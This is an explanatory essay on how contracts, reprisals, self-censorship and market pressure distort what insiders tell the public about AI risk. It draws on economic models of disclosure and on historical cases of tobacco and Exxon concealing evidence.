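# How political and commercial pressure distorts public communication about AI risk

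## What counts as distorted communication about risk?

In risk communication, people who know about a danger inform the people it could hurt. Those who know the most about it often work for the company that makes the product or for a government that will have to answer for the harm, or they depend on one of the two for money. They may therefore have reasons to withhold some of what they believe from the public, or to exaggerate it. This problem arose with tobacco, medicines and epidemics long before it arose with artificial intelligence (AI). A handful of AI companies now know far more than anyone else about what their newest models can do.

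People who have worked at those companies have dealt with it in opposite ways. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had worked there for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). His post drew more than 115 million views. A former employee of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, kept quieter. After moving to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, this person commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter wrote that many researchers, the commenter included, had felt unable to share their honest criticisms of AI companies beyond a few trusted people, so the public could not weigh those criticisms. The commenter put confidentiality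 agreements first among the forces holding back criticism on safety.

Distortion is the difference between what a speaker tells the public about a risk and what the speaker would say with nothing to gain or lose. The standard is the speaker's own belief, even if that belief is wrong. An engineer who believes the chance of an accident is one in ten but publishes one in a thousand has distorted the risk, even if the lower figure turns out to be right. If the engineer sincerely believed the lower figure, publishing it would not be distortion, even if the real chance were one in ten.

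Distortion takes several forms. Suppose a company's own testers find that the safeguards on a new model fail in one attempt out of ten. The company can publish nothing (silence), or publish the figure six months after the model goes on sale (delay). It can write that some residual risk remains, which is true of every product (vagueness). It can announce that the model is safe, though its testers do not believe it (false reassurance). Or it can publish forty pages on the model's electricity use and a single line on the safeguards (emphasis on a safer topic). This last form is probably the hardest to catch, because every sentence in the forty pages may be accurate.

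Public statements can also exaggerate risk. A product that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, and alarm can attract investors, donations or attention. Coxon evidently expected to be accused of exaggerating for gain, since he added that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". A month later the US senator Bernie Moreno accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of an "alarmist approach" in the run-up to the company's stock market listing, as Stan reported in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (2026). Fair or not, such accusations give other executives a reason to say less. Exaggerating one danger can also help to play down another. Coxon told Mills that "maybe excessive paranoia" inside the industry about OpenAI and about China helped people justify pushing ahead.

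### How pressure reaches the speaker

Communication is distorted most plainly when a superior orders an employee to drop a finding or change a number. A less blunt route is pre-publication review, which gives an employer or sponsor the right to inspect, change, delay or block a text. Reviewers often have good reasons for their cuts, such as catching errors or protecting secrets, but readers see only the finished text and cannot tell whether the review corrected an error or removed a finding.

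A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company, even with information that is not secret. Under the exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave departing staff, an employee with vested shares had sixty days to sign a release or lose the shares. Anyone who signed agreed not to make disparaging statements to any third party in a way calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and to keep the terms of the agreement secret. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the shares and recover its legal fees. The signer could still give information to state and federal agencies, so regulators could in principle learn things that the signer could not tell the public. But the signer also gave up any existing claim against the company over whistleblowing, as far as the law allowed. According to Quartz, OpenAI later said it would remove the clause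 from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual.

Pressure can also distort communication through reprisal, a penalty imposed because of what someone said. Dismissal and lawsuits are the familiar kinds. Article 19 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which protects people who report breaches of EU law, also lists demotion, pay cuts, refused training and bad references, and it bans threats and attempts as well as the acts themselves. The law firm KG Legal points out that omissions count too, so withholding a promotion can be a reprisal.

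That list fits the workplace, but companies and outside researchers have different things to lose. A funder may decline to renew a grant, a developer may cut off an evaluator's access to its models, and a government may cancel a contract or impose an official sanction. Some penalties are too mild to prove. The METR commenter mentioned companies becoming "a bit less excited to collaborate on research", enforcing confidentiality more strictly against a critic, or making life harder for the critic's colleagues.

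Proving that an act was a reprisal requires proving the reason for it, and the two sides seldom agree on that reason. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote an open letter to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that they had followed the company's working norms and that their dismissal was frightening former colleagues out of speaking. OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). If OpenAI is right about its reasons, the dismissals may not have been reprisals, but they could still have frightened the remaining staff.

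A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to a superior, a regulator or the public. The definition has to include danger because AI companies can legally take serious risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may not break any existing law. The European Union justified its whistleblower directive by saying that insiders are often the first to learn of a threat to the public, but that fear of retaliation often discourages them from reporting it.

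### Pressure that nobody has to apply

Self-censorship is withholding or softening a statement to avoid an expected penalty, without an order to do so. It often makes actual punishment unnecessary. The psychologist Daniel Bar-Tal, whose definition Penney (2022) cites in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, limits the term to cases without formal obstacles. Someone who keeps quiet about exactly what a contract covers is therefore obeying the contract, but they are self-censoring if, to be safe, they also keep quiet about things it may not cover.

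The line is hard to draw in practice because the terms of these agreements are unclear. The *Canaries* post first interpreted OpenAI's agreement as a ban on any action that might damage the company's finances. Jacob Hilton objected that the passage only barred people from poaching OpenAI's business relationships, and the writers conceded that he might be right. A cautious signer will act on the broader interpretation. After OpenAI released people from the non-disparagement clause, one former employee still didn't discuss the clause publicly because the promise to keep it secret seemed to apply. The employee spoke only after asking the company for permission.

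In *Self-censorship in academia*, Kováts and Rónay likewise report that loosely worded prohibitions, which leaders enforce at their discretion, make self-censorship more likely, while people censor themselves less in organisations whose decisions they regard as fair and consistent. Korbak and colleagues made the same complaint about their dismissal, writing that if conduct that was normal last month is now a firing offence, everyone "is left guessing where the line is". They had a stake in the dispute and were describing the mood of an office they had just left, so their letter is better evidence of how rules can frighten people than of how many people at OpenAI were afraid.

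A chilling effect is self-censorship among people who were not themselves punished but who saw punishment or expected it. The term comes from US free-speech law, where Youn (2013) describes it as a government action indirectly deterring a speaker. According to Middle Tennessee State University, Justice Brennan reasoned in an early Supreme Court opinion on the subject that a defendant convicted under an unconstitutional law could appeal, but that the appeal would not help third parties who had kept silent in the meantime. An employer can chill speech in the same way, because dismissing one person can deter the colleagues who remain.

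Penney argues that lawyers have defined chilling effects too narrowly. On the standard account, which goes back to a 1978 article by Frederick Schauer, fear of legal punishment makes people stay silent. Penney thinks people mostly keep talking but conform to what they believe those around them expect. If that is right, counting only the cases where people stay silent will miss much of the damage. A researcher who is worried about AI but works at a confident company may sound optimistic in an interview, and one whose friends and funders are all alarmed may express more alarm than the evidence has led them to feel.

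### State, employer and market

Pressure from the state, an employer and the market leaves different kinds of evidence. A government that fines a company or cancels its contract usually has to do so in writing. An employer can move someone to a duller job and give any reason it likes. Market pressure involves no orders. Investors value a company less if its product scares them, or more if the scare makes the product look powerful, and a company that pauses to warn people may fall behind one that does not. Owning shares exposes individual employees to this pressure. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he still had a financial interest in the industry.

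Political and commercial pressure combine when a company has a government as a customer. Suppose a defence ministry buys a great deal from an AI company, and an official remarks informally that the company's published warnings are unhelpful. The official makes no threat, but the executives consider the value of the contract and ask the legal department to review research papers on the subject before publication. The lawyers cannot tell exactly what would annoy the ministry, so they cut more than they may need to. A researcher who had a paragraph cut from one paper then leaves similar material out of the next. An investigator would find no government order silencing the researcher, because none was given.

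The same contract may also give the company's employees some whistleblower protection. *The California Report* notes that public-sector whistleblower rules, which are generally stronger than those for private employees, can in some cases cover staff of a private company that sells AI to the government.

### What is not distortion

Honest disagreement is the most important thing this definition excludes. Two researchers can honestly report different levels of alarm about the same test results. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He replied publicly to Coxon's resignation, saying that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). A colleague who thought Coxon was wrong and said so would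 have been just as honest. Hubinger's reply also shows that some people speak frankly while still employed at the company.

Trade secrecy is a borderline case. A company that hides how it trained a model does so for money, and would presumably publish the method otherwise. But the method is information about how to build the product, and distortion concerns what people learn about its risk. Hiding the method therefore counts as distortion only when the secret is itself the danger, or when outsiders need it to judge the danger. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* treats trade secrecy as a possible obstacle to disclosure and suggests whistleblowing as one way around it. Contracts can also define secrets very broadly. OpenAI's exit agreement sensibly dealt with secrets and disparagement in separate paragraphs, but its examples of proprietary information included "policies,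 operational procedures, staffing, practices", which would seem to cover a company's decision to halve its safety team.

Withholding details that would help an attacker is not distortion either, provided the speaker still reports the danger. A laboratory that finds a way to make a model give instructions for a weapon can say that the method exists and how often it works without describing it. The laboratory would withhold the method even if publishing it carried no penalty, because the reason is the harm to other people. An organisation can also choose who speaks for it without distorting anything, for example by allowing only the press office to talk to journalists. This becomes a problem if the press office says something that the organisation's experts do not believe and nobody else may correct it.

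### The test and the evidence for it

In all these cases, communication is distorted if it would have been different without the penalty or reward. This test works fairly well for the four groups of motives for self-censorship that Kováts and Rónay list. Silence from fear of sanctions or for personal gain is distortion. Silence from a belief that speaking would change nothing is not, because the person would stay silent even without a penalty. Silence to protect others can be either. Protecting an informant's identity is ordinary decency, but keeping quiet so that a company does not punish one's colleagues is distortion, because the penalty is real even though it would fall on someone else.

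So the existence of a gag also does not prove that it changed what anyone said. The METR commenter had signed OpenAI's agreement but could not recall the financial penalty ever affecting a decision. The commenter thought signing had probably had some effect, because they wanted to be known as someone who keeps agreements and whom companies can trust with confidential information. That pressure is milder than the threat of financial ruin, and an outsider reading only the contract would have wrongly guessed that the penalty was what mattered.

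Nobody can observe what a person would have said without the penalty, but four kinds of evidence come close enough to be useful.

Internal documents record what people told each other when they did not expect the public to read it. If a company's scientists tell their managers one thing and the managers tell customers another, the difference is nearly a direct measurement of distortion. But people also write memos with an audience in mind, and a safety team that wants a bigger budget may overstate a danger to its bosses.

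Comparing a person's statements before and after they leave a job can help show how their employer influenced what they said. The comparison is imperfect because people who leave may have changed their minds or developed a grievance, and many still own shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreement banned those who signed it from criticizing the company after they left, so their silence is poor evidence that they had no criticisms.

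Confidential surveys reduce the penalty for speaking openly by withholding respondents' names. Unlike a collection of individual cases, they can show how common self-censorship is. Kováts and Rónay warn that it is still hard to measure, because from the outside it looks like conformity or having no opinion, and people who have absorbed a prohibition may not admit to themselves that they are obeying it. The METR commenter favoured a public version, in which a company would mark specific promises and its employees could anonymously attach caveats.

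Court records can be the strongest of the four, because a court can compel a company to hand over documents and can question witnesses under oath. But they cover only disputes that someone took to court, and they often appear years after the public needed the information. Contracts can also keep disputes out of court. In OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement, the company and the departing employee gave up their right to a judge or jury and agreed to take almost any dispute over the agreement to private arbitration in San Francisco.

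## Why do informed people stay silent, and what does silence tell us?

Someone who knows about a hidden hazard has to weigh what a warning might achieve against what it might cost. In its simplest form, speaking is worthwhile if

p × V > q × C

where p is the chance that speaking helps, V is the value of that help, q is the chance of reprisal and C is what the reprisal would cost the speaker.

The whole public shares V, but one person bears C. Suppose an engineer's warning has a 5% chance of preventing an accident that would cost a million people $100 each. On average, the warning is worth $5 million to the public, but the engineer, as one of the million, can expect to gain only $5. If giving the warning carries a 30% chance of losing a job worth $200,000 to the engineer, the expected loss is $60,000. The public would gain about eighty times what the engineer would lose, but a purely selfish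 engineer would still keep quiet.

Most people aren't purely selfish. This engineer would speak up if a stranger's dollar mattered even a little over 1% as much as the engineer's own. So when the possible harm is large and a warning has a reasonable chance of working, fairly ordinary decency should be enough to outweigh a frightening penalty. But if the engineer expects managers to ignore the warning, and puts its chance of preventing the accident at 0.05%, the public's expected gain shrinks to $50,000, and even a perfect altruist might stay silent. An employer can therefore keep its staff quiet without threatening anyone, by ignoring the people who complain.

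### When everyone hides the same opinion

In a large population, one person's chance of changing anything may be close to zero. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses this to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. Because a single citizen has so little influence over who governs, the benefits of a better government don't affect the decision to speak. That decision depends instead on reputation (the rewards and punishments for taking a side) and integrity (the discomfort of saying something one doesn't believe). When reputation outweighs integrity, people publicly support what they privately oppose, which Kuran calls preference falsification.

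The reward for joining a side grows with the number of people already on it, so each person has a threshold for how many others must join first. Suppose ten engineers all privately think a product is dangerous. Nine of them would object once one, two, three and so on up to nine colleagues had objected. The tenth would also object once one colleague had. All ten stay silent because nobody will go first, and each may conclude that the others are content. If the tenth engineer were slightly braver and went first, all ten would end up objecting. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population agrees completely with the opposition and nobody admits it.

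His main case is Iran, where a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure in September 1977, sixteen months before the monarchy fell. The following spring, Ayatollah Khomeini was publicly predicting the regime's collapse but told close associates that the Shah would survive. *Now out of Never* applies the same theory to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of their governments "misled everyone, including themselves" about the chances of an uprising.

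These failures of prediction fit the theory but don't prove it, since opinion may have changed faster than anyone expected. Iranians' accounts from after the revolution can't settle the matter either, because by Kuran's own reasoning, people who had privately preferred the Shah had good reason to hide it by then.

Experiments give better evidence. Braghieri's draft *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2021) describes one that Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott ran in Saudi Arabia. Young men underestimated how many of their peers supported women working outside the home. When the researchers told some of them the true level of support, those who were married became more willing to let their wives take jobs. Their false belief about their peers' opinions had evidently been affecting what they did.

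Kuran's theory is about political preferences, and it applies only partly to knowledge of danger. It fits questions such as how many people in the industry are worried, because one more person speaking up changes little. When one engineer has the only record of a failed test, the theory fits poorly, because that engineer could change a great deal by speaking.

### Why an honest adviser might mislead

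People can also distort the truth for unselfish reasons. In the model in *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), an honest adviser has the same goals as the decision-maker and cares about reputation only in order to be believed next time.

Suppose a minister asks an adviser whether a product is dangerous. The minister thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or an alarmist who always reports danger. The adviser's evidence is right three times out of four. If an honest adviser reports danger, then by Morris's formula the minister's trust falls from 50% to 43% even if the danger turns out to be real, because alarmists report every real danger while honest advisers, whose evidence is imperfect, report only three-quarters of them. If the danger turns out not to be real, trust falls to 20%. A report of safety raises it to 100%, since no alarmist would have made it.

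So an honest adviser with evidence of danger has a reason to report safety, even when certain that events will prove the danger real. If the minister instead suspected the adviser of working for the industry, an honest adviser would be tempted to exaggerate the danger. If the minister suspected both kinds of bias, and the adviser could choose from a wide range of statements, Morris expects the statements to cluster in the middle. An AI researcher seems to be in this position when some listeners suspect hype and others suspect a cover-up.

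When future influence matters enough compared with the present decision, honest advisers report safety so often that alarmists gain little by reporting danger, and the adviser's statements end up carrying no information. But this is guaranteed only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, so the model doesn't imply that advisers will hide a catastrophe to protect their reputations. The minister's suspicion also has benefits, because it gives alarmists a reason to restrain themselves and helps the minister identify them.

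The result depends on what Morris calls "soft" information, meaning an expert's judgement that nobody else can check. If the adviser can show the minister the test results, concern for reputation favours honesty. Forecasts about AI systems that nobody has built yet are extremely soft, whereas a measured failure rate is fairly easy to check. The result is also weaker if honest advisers like telling the truth.

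Braghieri tested part of this on students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who rated their agreement with statements on sensitive subjects such as trigger warnings and reparations for slavery. He promised half of them anonymity and hinted to the rest that fellow students might see their answers and names. The second group's answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the view that students considered more acceptable on campus.

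If every student had exaggerated by the same amount, listeners could have corrected for it, as employers do with letters of recommendation they know are inflated. But moderates and conservatives shifted their answers more than liberals did, and the public answers were 25 to 50% less informative about the students' characteristics and behaviour. Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure* reports that the later version of the study covered two campuses and put the loss at 30 to 50%. The published paper, Braghieri (2024), adds that the audience's partial naivety made the loss worse.

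The pressure in this experiment was mild, and the subject was opinion, not technical fact. An expert who could lose a job might shade the truth more than a student who could lose some popularity, but might shade it less if colleagues could check the facts. The experiment also did not test the strangest part of Morris's theory, that a speaker can lose trust by being right.

### When silence should alarm the listener

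Companies often have good news they can prove, and economists have argued that people should be suspicious when such companies stay silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box of up to 100 apples, who may stay silent but may not lie. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to speak, and so on down to the seller with an empty box. Buyers should therefore assume that a silent seller has no apples.

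Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. If buyers assume the worst about anything he withholds, his best strategy is to reveal everything that matters to their decision. By this logic, a company that publishes no safety results for its new product probably has bad ones.

The argument needs strong assumptions. Grossman assumes that buyers can check a claim for free and know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom admits that his buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." In practice, a company may stay silent because it never ran the test, or because publishing the result would help an attacker.

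Companies that hide bad results are hard to distinguish from companies that have no results to publish. Suppose that 50 companies sell safe products and 50 sell unsafe ones, and that half of each group has run a safety test. The 25 companies with good results publish them. The other 75 stay silent, 25 because their results were bad and 50 because they never ran a test. Fifty of those 75 sell unsafe products, so a company's silence raises the chance that its product is unsafe from one-half to two-thirds, which is still far from proof.

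Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that each omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported.

Real listeners are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports on a simple laboratory disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the missing information, at least without repeated feedback on their mistakes. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, so they had good reason to expect withholding to work. The public rarely gets such feedback about hidden hazards, because they may take years to come to light.

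### How much silence should reassure

Unlike the apple seller, an insider who could warn of a hazard usually has nothing to report if there isn't one. Silence from insiders is therefore some evidence that there is no hazard, and the more freely they can speak, the stronger that evidence is.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 products have a serious hidden hazard, so a given product has a 20% chance of being hazardous before anyone speaks. If insiders warn about 80% of the hazards and never warn about a safe product, they give 160 warnings and stay silent about 40 hazardous products and all 800 safe ones. Of the 840 products with no warning, 40 are hazardous, so silence lowers the chance of a hazard from 20% to 4.8%.

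Now suppose that pressure cuts the warning rate to 20%. Insiders warn about 40 hazardous products and stay silent about 160. With the 800 safe ones, that makes 960 products without a warning, of which 16.7% are hazardous. Silence is now almost no evidence of safety, because the rate among all products is 20%. Someone who doesn't know about the pressure will still put the chance that a product without a warning is hazardous at 4.8%, less than a third of the true figure.

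Silence from several insiders is better evidence of safety than silence from one only to the extent that they decide independently whether to speak. If five insiders knew about each hazard and each independently had a 20% chance of giving a warning, silence from all five would lower the chance of a hazard from 20% to 7.6%. But people who work under the same contract, or who are each waiting for someone else to go first, don't decide independently. If the same fear silences all five together, their silence is no more informative than one person's, and the chance falls only to 16.7%.

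### Warnings given for gain

The example has so far assumed that every warning is sincere, so a warning always meant a hazard. Suppose instead that insiders warn about 80% of the hazards but also about 10% of the safe products, perhaps to attract attention or funding. They would then give 160 true warnings and 80 false ones, so only two-thirds of warnings would indicate a hazard. The table extends the example to cases that combine pressure and exaggeration.

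| Warning rate if there is a hazard | Warning rate if there is none | Chance of a hazard after a warning | Chance of a hazard after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 100% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% | 16.7% |
| 80% | 10% | 66.7% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 10% | 33.3% | 18.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Exaggeration mostly makes warnings less informative, while pressure alone makes only silence less informative. When pressure is added to exaggeration, warnings become even less informative, because pressure removes true warnings and leaves the false ones. In the last row, the public learns nothing from either warnings or silence. Morris found the same outcome when advisers care too much about their reputations.

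The two problems probably also make each other worse. False alarms make listeners less likely to act on a true warning, which lowers p and gives honest insiders less reason to take the risk. Reprisals may deter honest insiders more than opportunists, since opportunists expect some private gain to weigh against the penalty.

Listeners can partly correct for this by asking what someone gave up to give a warning. Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares when he resigned, which makes it less likely that he invented a danger for money. His sacrifice is evidence that he believed the warning, but he could still have been wrong.

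## How did companies hide or soften evidence of danger?

Lawsuits, journalists and inquiries have made some companies' internal documents public. Those from the tobacco industry and the oil company Exxon record what scientists told managers, which anyone can now compare with what the companies told the public. Two drug companies, Boots and Apotex, tried to stop outside researchers from reporting their unwelcome results.

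### Tobacco companies paid for doubt

In February 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the published research on cancer for the company and wrote that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. That December the heads of America's biggest tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan their response to such research, as TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* recounts.

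The tobacco companies published the response on January 4, 1954, as a full-page advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". According to *TIRC Announced*, a chronology in an archive of industry documents at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), it ran in more than 400 newspapers and was meant to reach 43 million Americans. The companies told readers that they believed their products did not injure health and that they put people's health above every other consideration in their business. They promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" and to put a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" in charge.

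The new research body was the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The companies had promised the public impartial research, but they put their public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, in charge of the committee. Hill & Knowlton ran it from offices one floor below the firm's own in the Empire State Building.

The advertisement alone is weak evidence that the companies were hiding what they believed. Some independent scientists still doubted in 1954 that smoking caused cancer, and Teague was one chemist summarising other people's work. The companies' later statements about nicotine are harder to excuse. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in a confidential memo that nicotine is addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under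 oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

The companies also studied passive smoking, which threatened them more because it harms people who never chose to smoke. In the 1980s a Philip Morris laboratory in Cologne exposed animals to the smoke that drifts off the burning end of a cigarette. Schick and Glantz, who reviewed the laboratory's reports in *Tobacco Control* in 2005, concluded that this smoke was about four times as toxic per gram as the smoke that smokers inhale. Philip Morris had published little of this research.

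Meanwhile doctors and officials were reading review articles, which summarise many studies. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, tested what predicted a review's conclusion. They searched medical databases and symposium proceedings and found 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Authors with tobacco industry ties wrote 31 of them, and 29 of those (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). When Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, industry ties were the only factor that still predicted the conclusion (odds ratio 88, 95% confidence interval 16 to 477).

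The figure of 88 is an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of percentages. The odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for industry-linked reviews and 10 to 65 for the rest, and dividing one by the other gives about 94 before any adjustment. About 13% of the other reviews found no harm, and industry-linked reviews were about seven times as likely to do so. A BMJ news item, *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, reported that industry-linked reviews were 88 times more likely to find no harm, which is impossible because 88 times 13% is far more than 100%. The confidence interval is so wide because only two industry-linked reviews found any harm.

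Barnes and Bero could not show that money changed anyone's mind. The companies may have looked for researchers who already doubted the danger and paid them to write. Those researchers would not have been distorting anything by stating their sincere views, but the funding still changed what readers saw. Of all 106 reviews, 37% concluded there was no harm, nearly three times the share among reviews by authors without industry ties. Readers could hardly correct for this, because three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them.

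This doubt also appeared in the press. Of 272 newspaper and magazine articles on passive smoking research from 1981 to 1994, 62% concluded the research was controversial. Just over half of the newspaper articles quoted industry representatives, and magazines that accepted tobacco advertising were more likely to call the science unsettled.

### Exxon told different audiences different things

Exxon's scientists studied climate change from the late 1970s and published much of their work. Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil. When journalists published internal Exxon papers in 2015, ExxonMobil put a selection online and invited people to read them all and "make up your own mind".

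Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of opinion articles that Mobil and later ExxonMobil ran in *The New York Times*. They recorded whether each document acknowledged or expressed doubt that climate change is real and caused by humans, and whether it expressed doubt that the problem could be solved at an acceptable cost. One of them coded all the documents, and both independently coded a random sample of 36 documents, agreeing on 89% of the overall verdicts about human-caused warming.

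| Type of document | Documents | Took a position on human-caused warming | Share of those that acknowledged it | Share of all documents that doubted it was solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 72 | 47 | 83% | 3% |
| Internal | 32 | 20 | 80% | 9% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% | 19% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% | 64% |

Of the advertorials that took a position on human-caused warming, 81% expressed only doubt. In one from 1997, Mobil told readers that the science of climate change was "too uncertain" to justify a plan that could throw economies into turmoil.

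The 80% figure for internal documents depends on an allowance for reasonable doubt. Supran and Oreskes excused doubts about whether the world was warming in documents up to 1990, and doubts about whether humans were responsible in documents up to 1995. Those were the years when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, first reached each conclusion. Without this allowance, 61% of the internal documents that took a position both acknowledged and doubted human-caused warming, 17% only acknowledged it and 22% only doubted it.

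Exxon's managers were not secretly certain about global warming. In a 1982 briefing, Exxon staff wrote that there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was warming, but that their best estimate was a rise of 1.3 to 3.1°C if carbon dioxide doubled. The advertorials mentioned the uncertainty but mostly left out the estimate.

The internal papers and the advertorials barely overlap in time, which weakens the comparison a little. Nearly all the papers date from before 1990, and the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004. The best evidence from the advertorials' years is therefore the company's journal articles, which contradicted the advertorials throughout the late 1990s and early 2000s.

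Those articles were public, and Supran and Oreskes agree with ExxonMobil that the company did not suppress climate research. But few people read them. The median article had 21 citations from other authors, while the advertorials had millions of readers and cost roughly $31,000 each in 2016 dollars. The advertorials nearly always simplified the science in favour of doubt. Exxon's 1988–89 communications plan, which listed "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science among its aims, explains this better than an honest effort to simplify for a mass audience would.

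Some advertisements were also misleading in their details. In 2000 ExxonMobil used the oceanographer Lloyd Keigwin's graph of past sea temperatures in an advertorial called "Unsettled Science". Keigwin called this use of the data "very misleading", because the graph covered only the Sargasso Sea, not the whole planet.

### How good were the company's own forecasts?

Several of the papers contain predictions, which made a stricter test possible. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, found 16 temperature projections in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003. Twelve of the projections came from models that company scientists had built or run, usually with academic partners. The scientists had copied the other four from outside research.

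Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if predicted and measured warming matched within the 95% margin of error. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate. Some came from the same graph and differed only in their assumptions about future emissions. Counting each graph or table once, 10 of 12 (83%) were accurate. A projection can also be accurate by luck, if it assumes too much carbon dioxide but underestimates the gas's effect. When Supran and colleagues corrected for wrong assumptions about carbon dioxide levels, 12 of the 16 were accurate.

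The projections averaged 0.20°C of future warming per decade, plus or minus 0.04. Eighteen projections by academic and government scientists averaged 0.19, plus or minus 0.03. Because vague predictions pass a consistency test more easily, Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% means perfect agreement with later temperatures and zero means no better than assuming no warming. The 16 projections averaged 67%, plus or minus 7 points, and the academic and government ones averaged 69%. The earliest of the 16, from 1977, overestimated the warming and scored poorly.

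Distortion depends on what the company scientists believed, not on whether they were right, so the most useful result is the uncertainty in their forecasts, which was about ±21%, close to the ±16% for independent scientists. The company scientists never suggested that human-caused warming might not happen.

By this standard, some of Exxon's public statements were worse than others. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming. Exxon's scientists had expected the human effect to become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, so Raymond's claim was not far from their forecasts. But in 2001 Haroon Kheshgi, the company's main climate scientist, co-wrote an IPCC report that attributed most recent warming to human activities. In 2013 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, was still telling shareholders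 that the main causes of climate change were uncertain.

### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil objects mainly to how Supran and Oreskes chose their documents. Swarup (2020), then the company's vice president for research, made its case in *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*. According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020), he argued that the study compared Mobil's advertisements with Exxon's science, although the companies were separate until 1999. He also said that Greenpeace, which campaigns against ExxonMobil, had "cherry-picked" the advertorials from a much larger set.

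The objection about Mobil has some merit. The American Spectator's *The #ExxonKnew Climate Change Smear Campaign* (2020), an opinion piece that sides with the company, says that 70% of the public documents were Mobil's alone, while more than 95% of the internal ones were Exxon's. If Mobil knew nothing of Exxon's research, Mobil's advertisements might have been sincere.

But Mobil had its own information. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) cites a 1983 Mobil status report in which staff noted that a doubling of carbon dioxide might warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C. The staff admitted "considerable scientific uncertainty" but also warned that public concern could lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. The merger also can't explain why the combined company kept publishing doubts after 1999.

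Supran and Oreskes tested the complaint about cherry-picking in a 2020 addendum, searching *The New York Times* archive and screening 1,448 advertisements. For 1989 to 2004 they found 39 that took a position on human-caused warming, and 72% of those expressed doubt. They say this reinforces their finding. The new figure rests on more documents, but it is lower than the original 81%, and for 1972 to 2009 the share was 51%. The original selection seems to have exaggerated the pattern somewhat without creating it. ExxonMobil also has weak grounds for complaining about the internal papers, since it had published 22 of the 32 itself.

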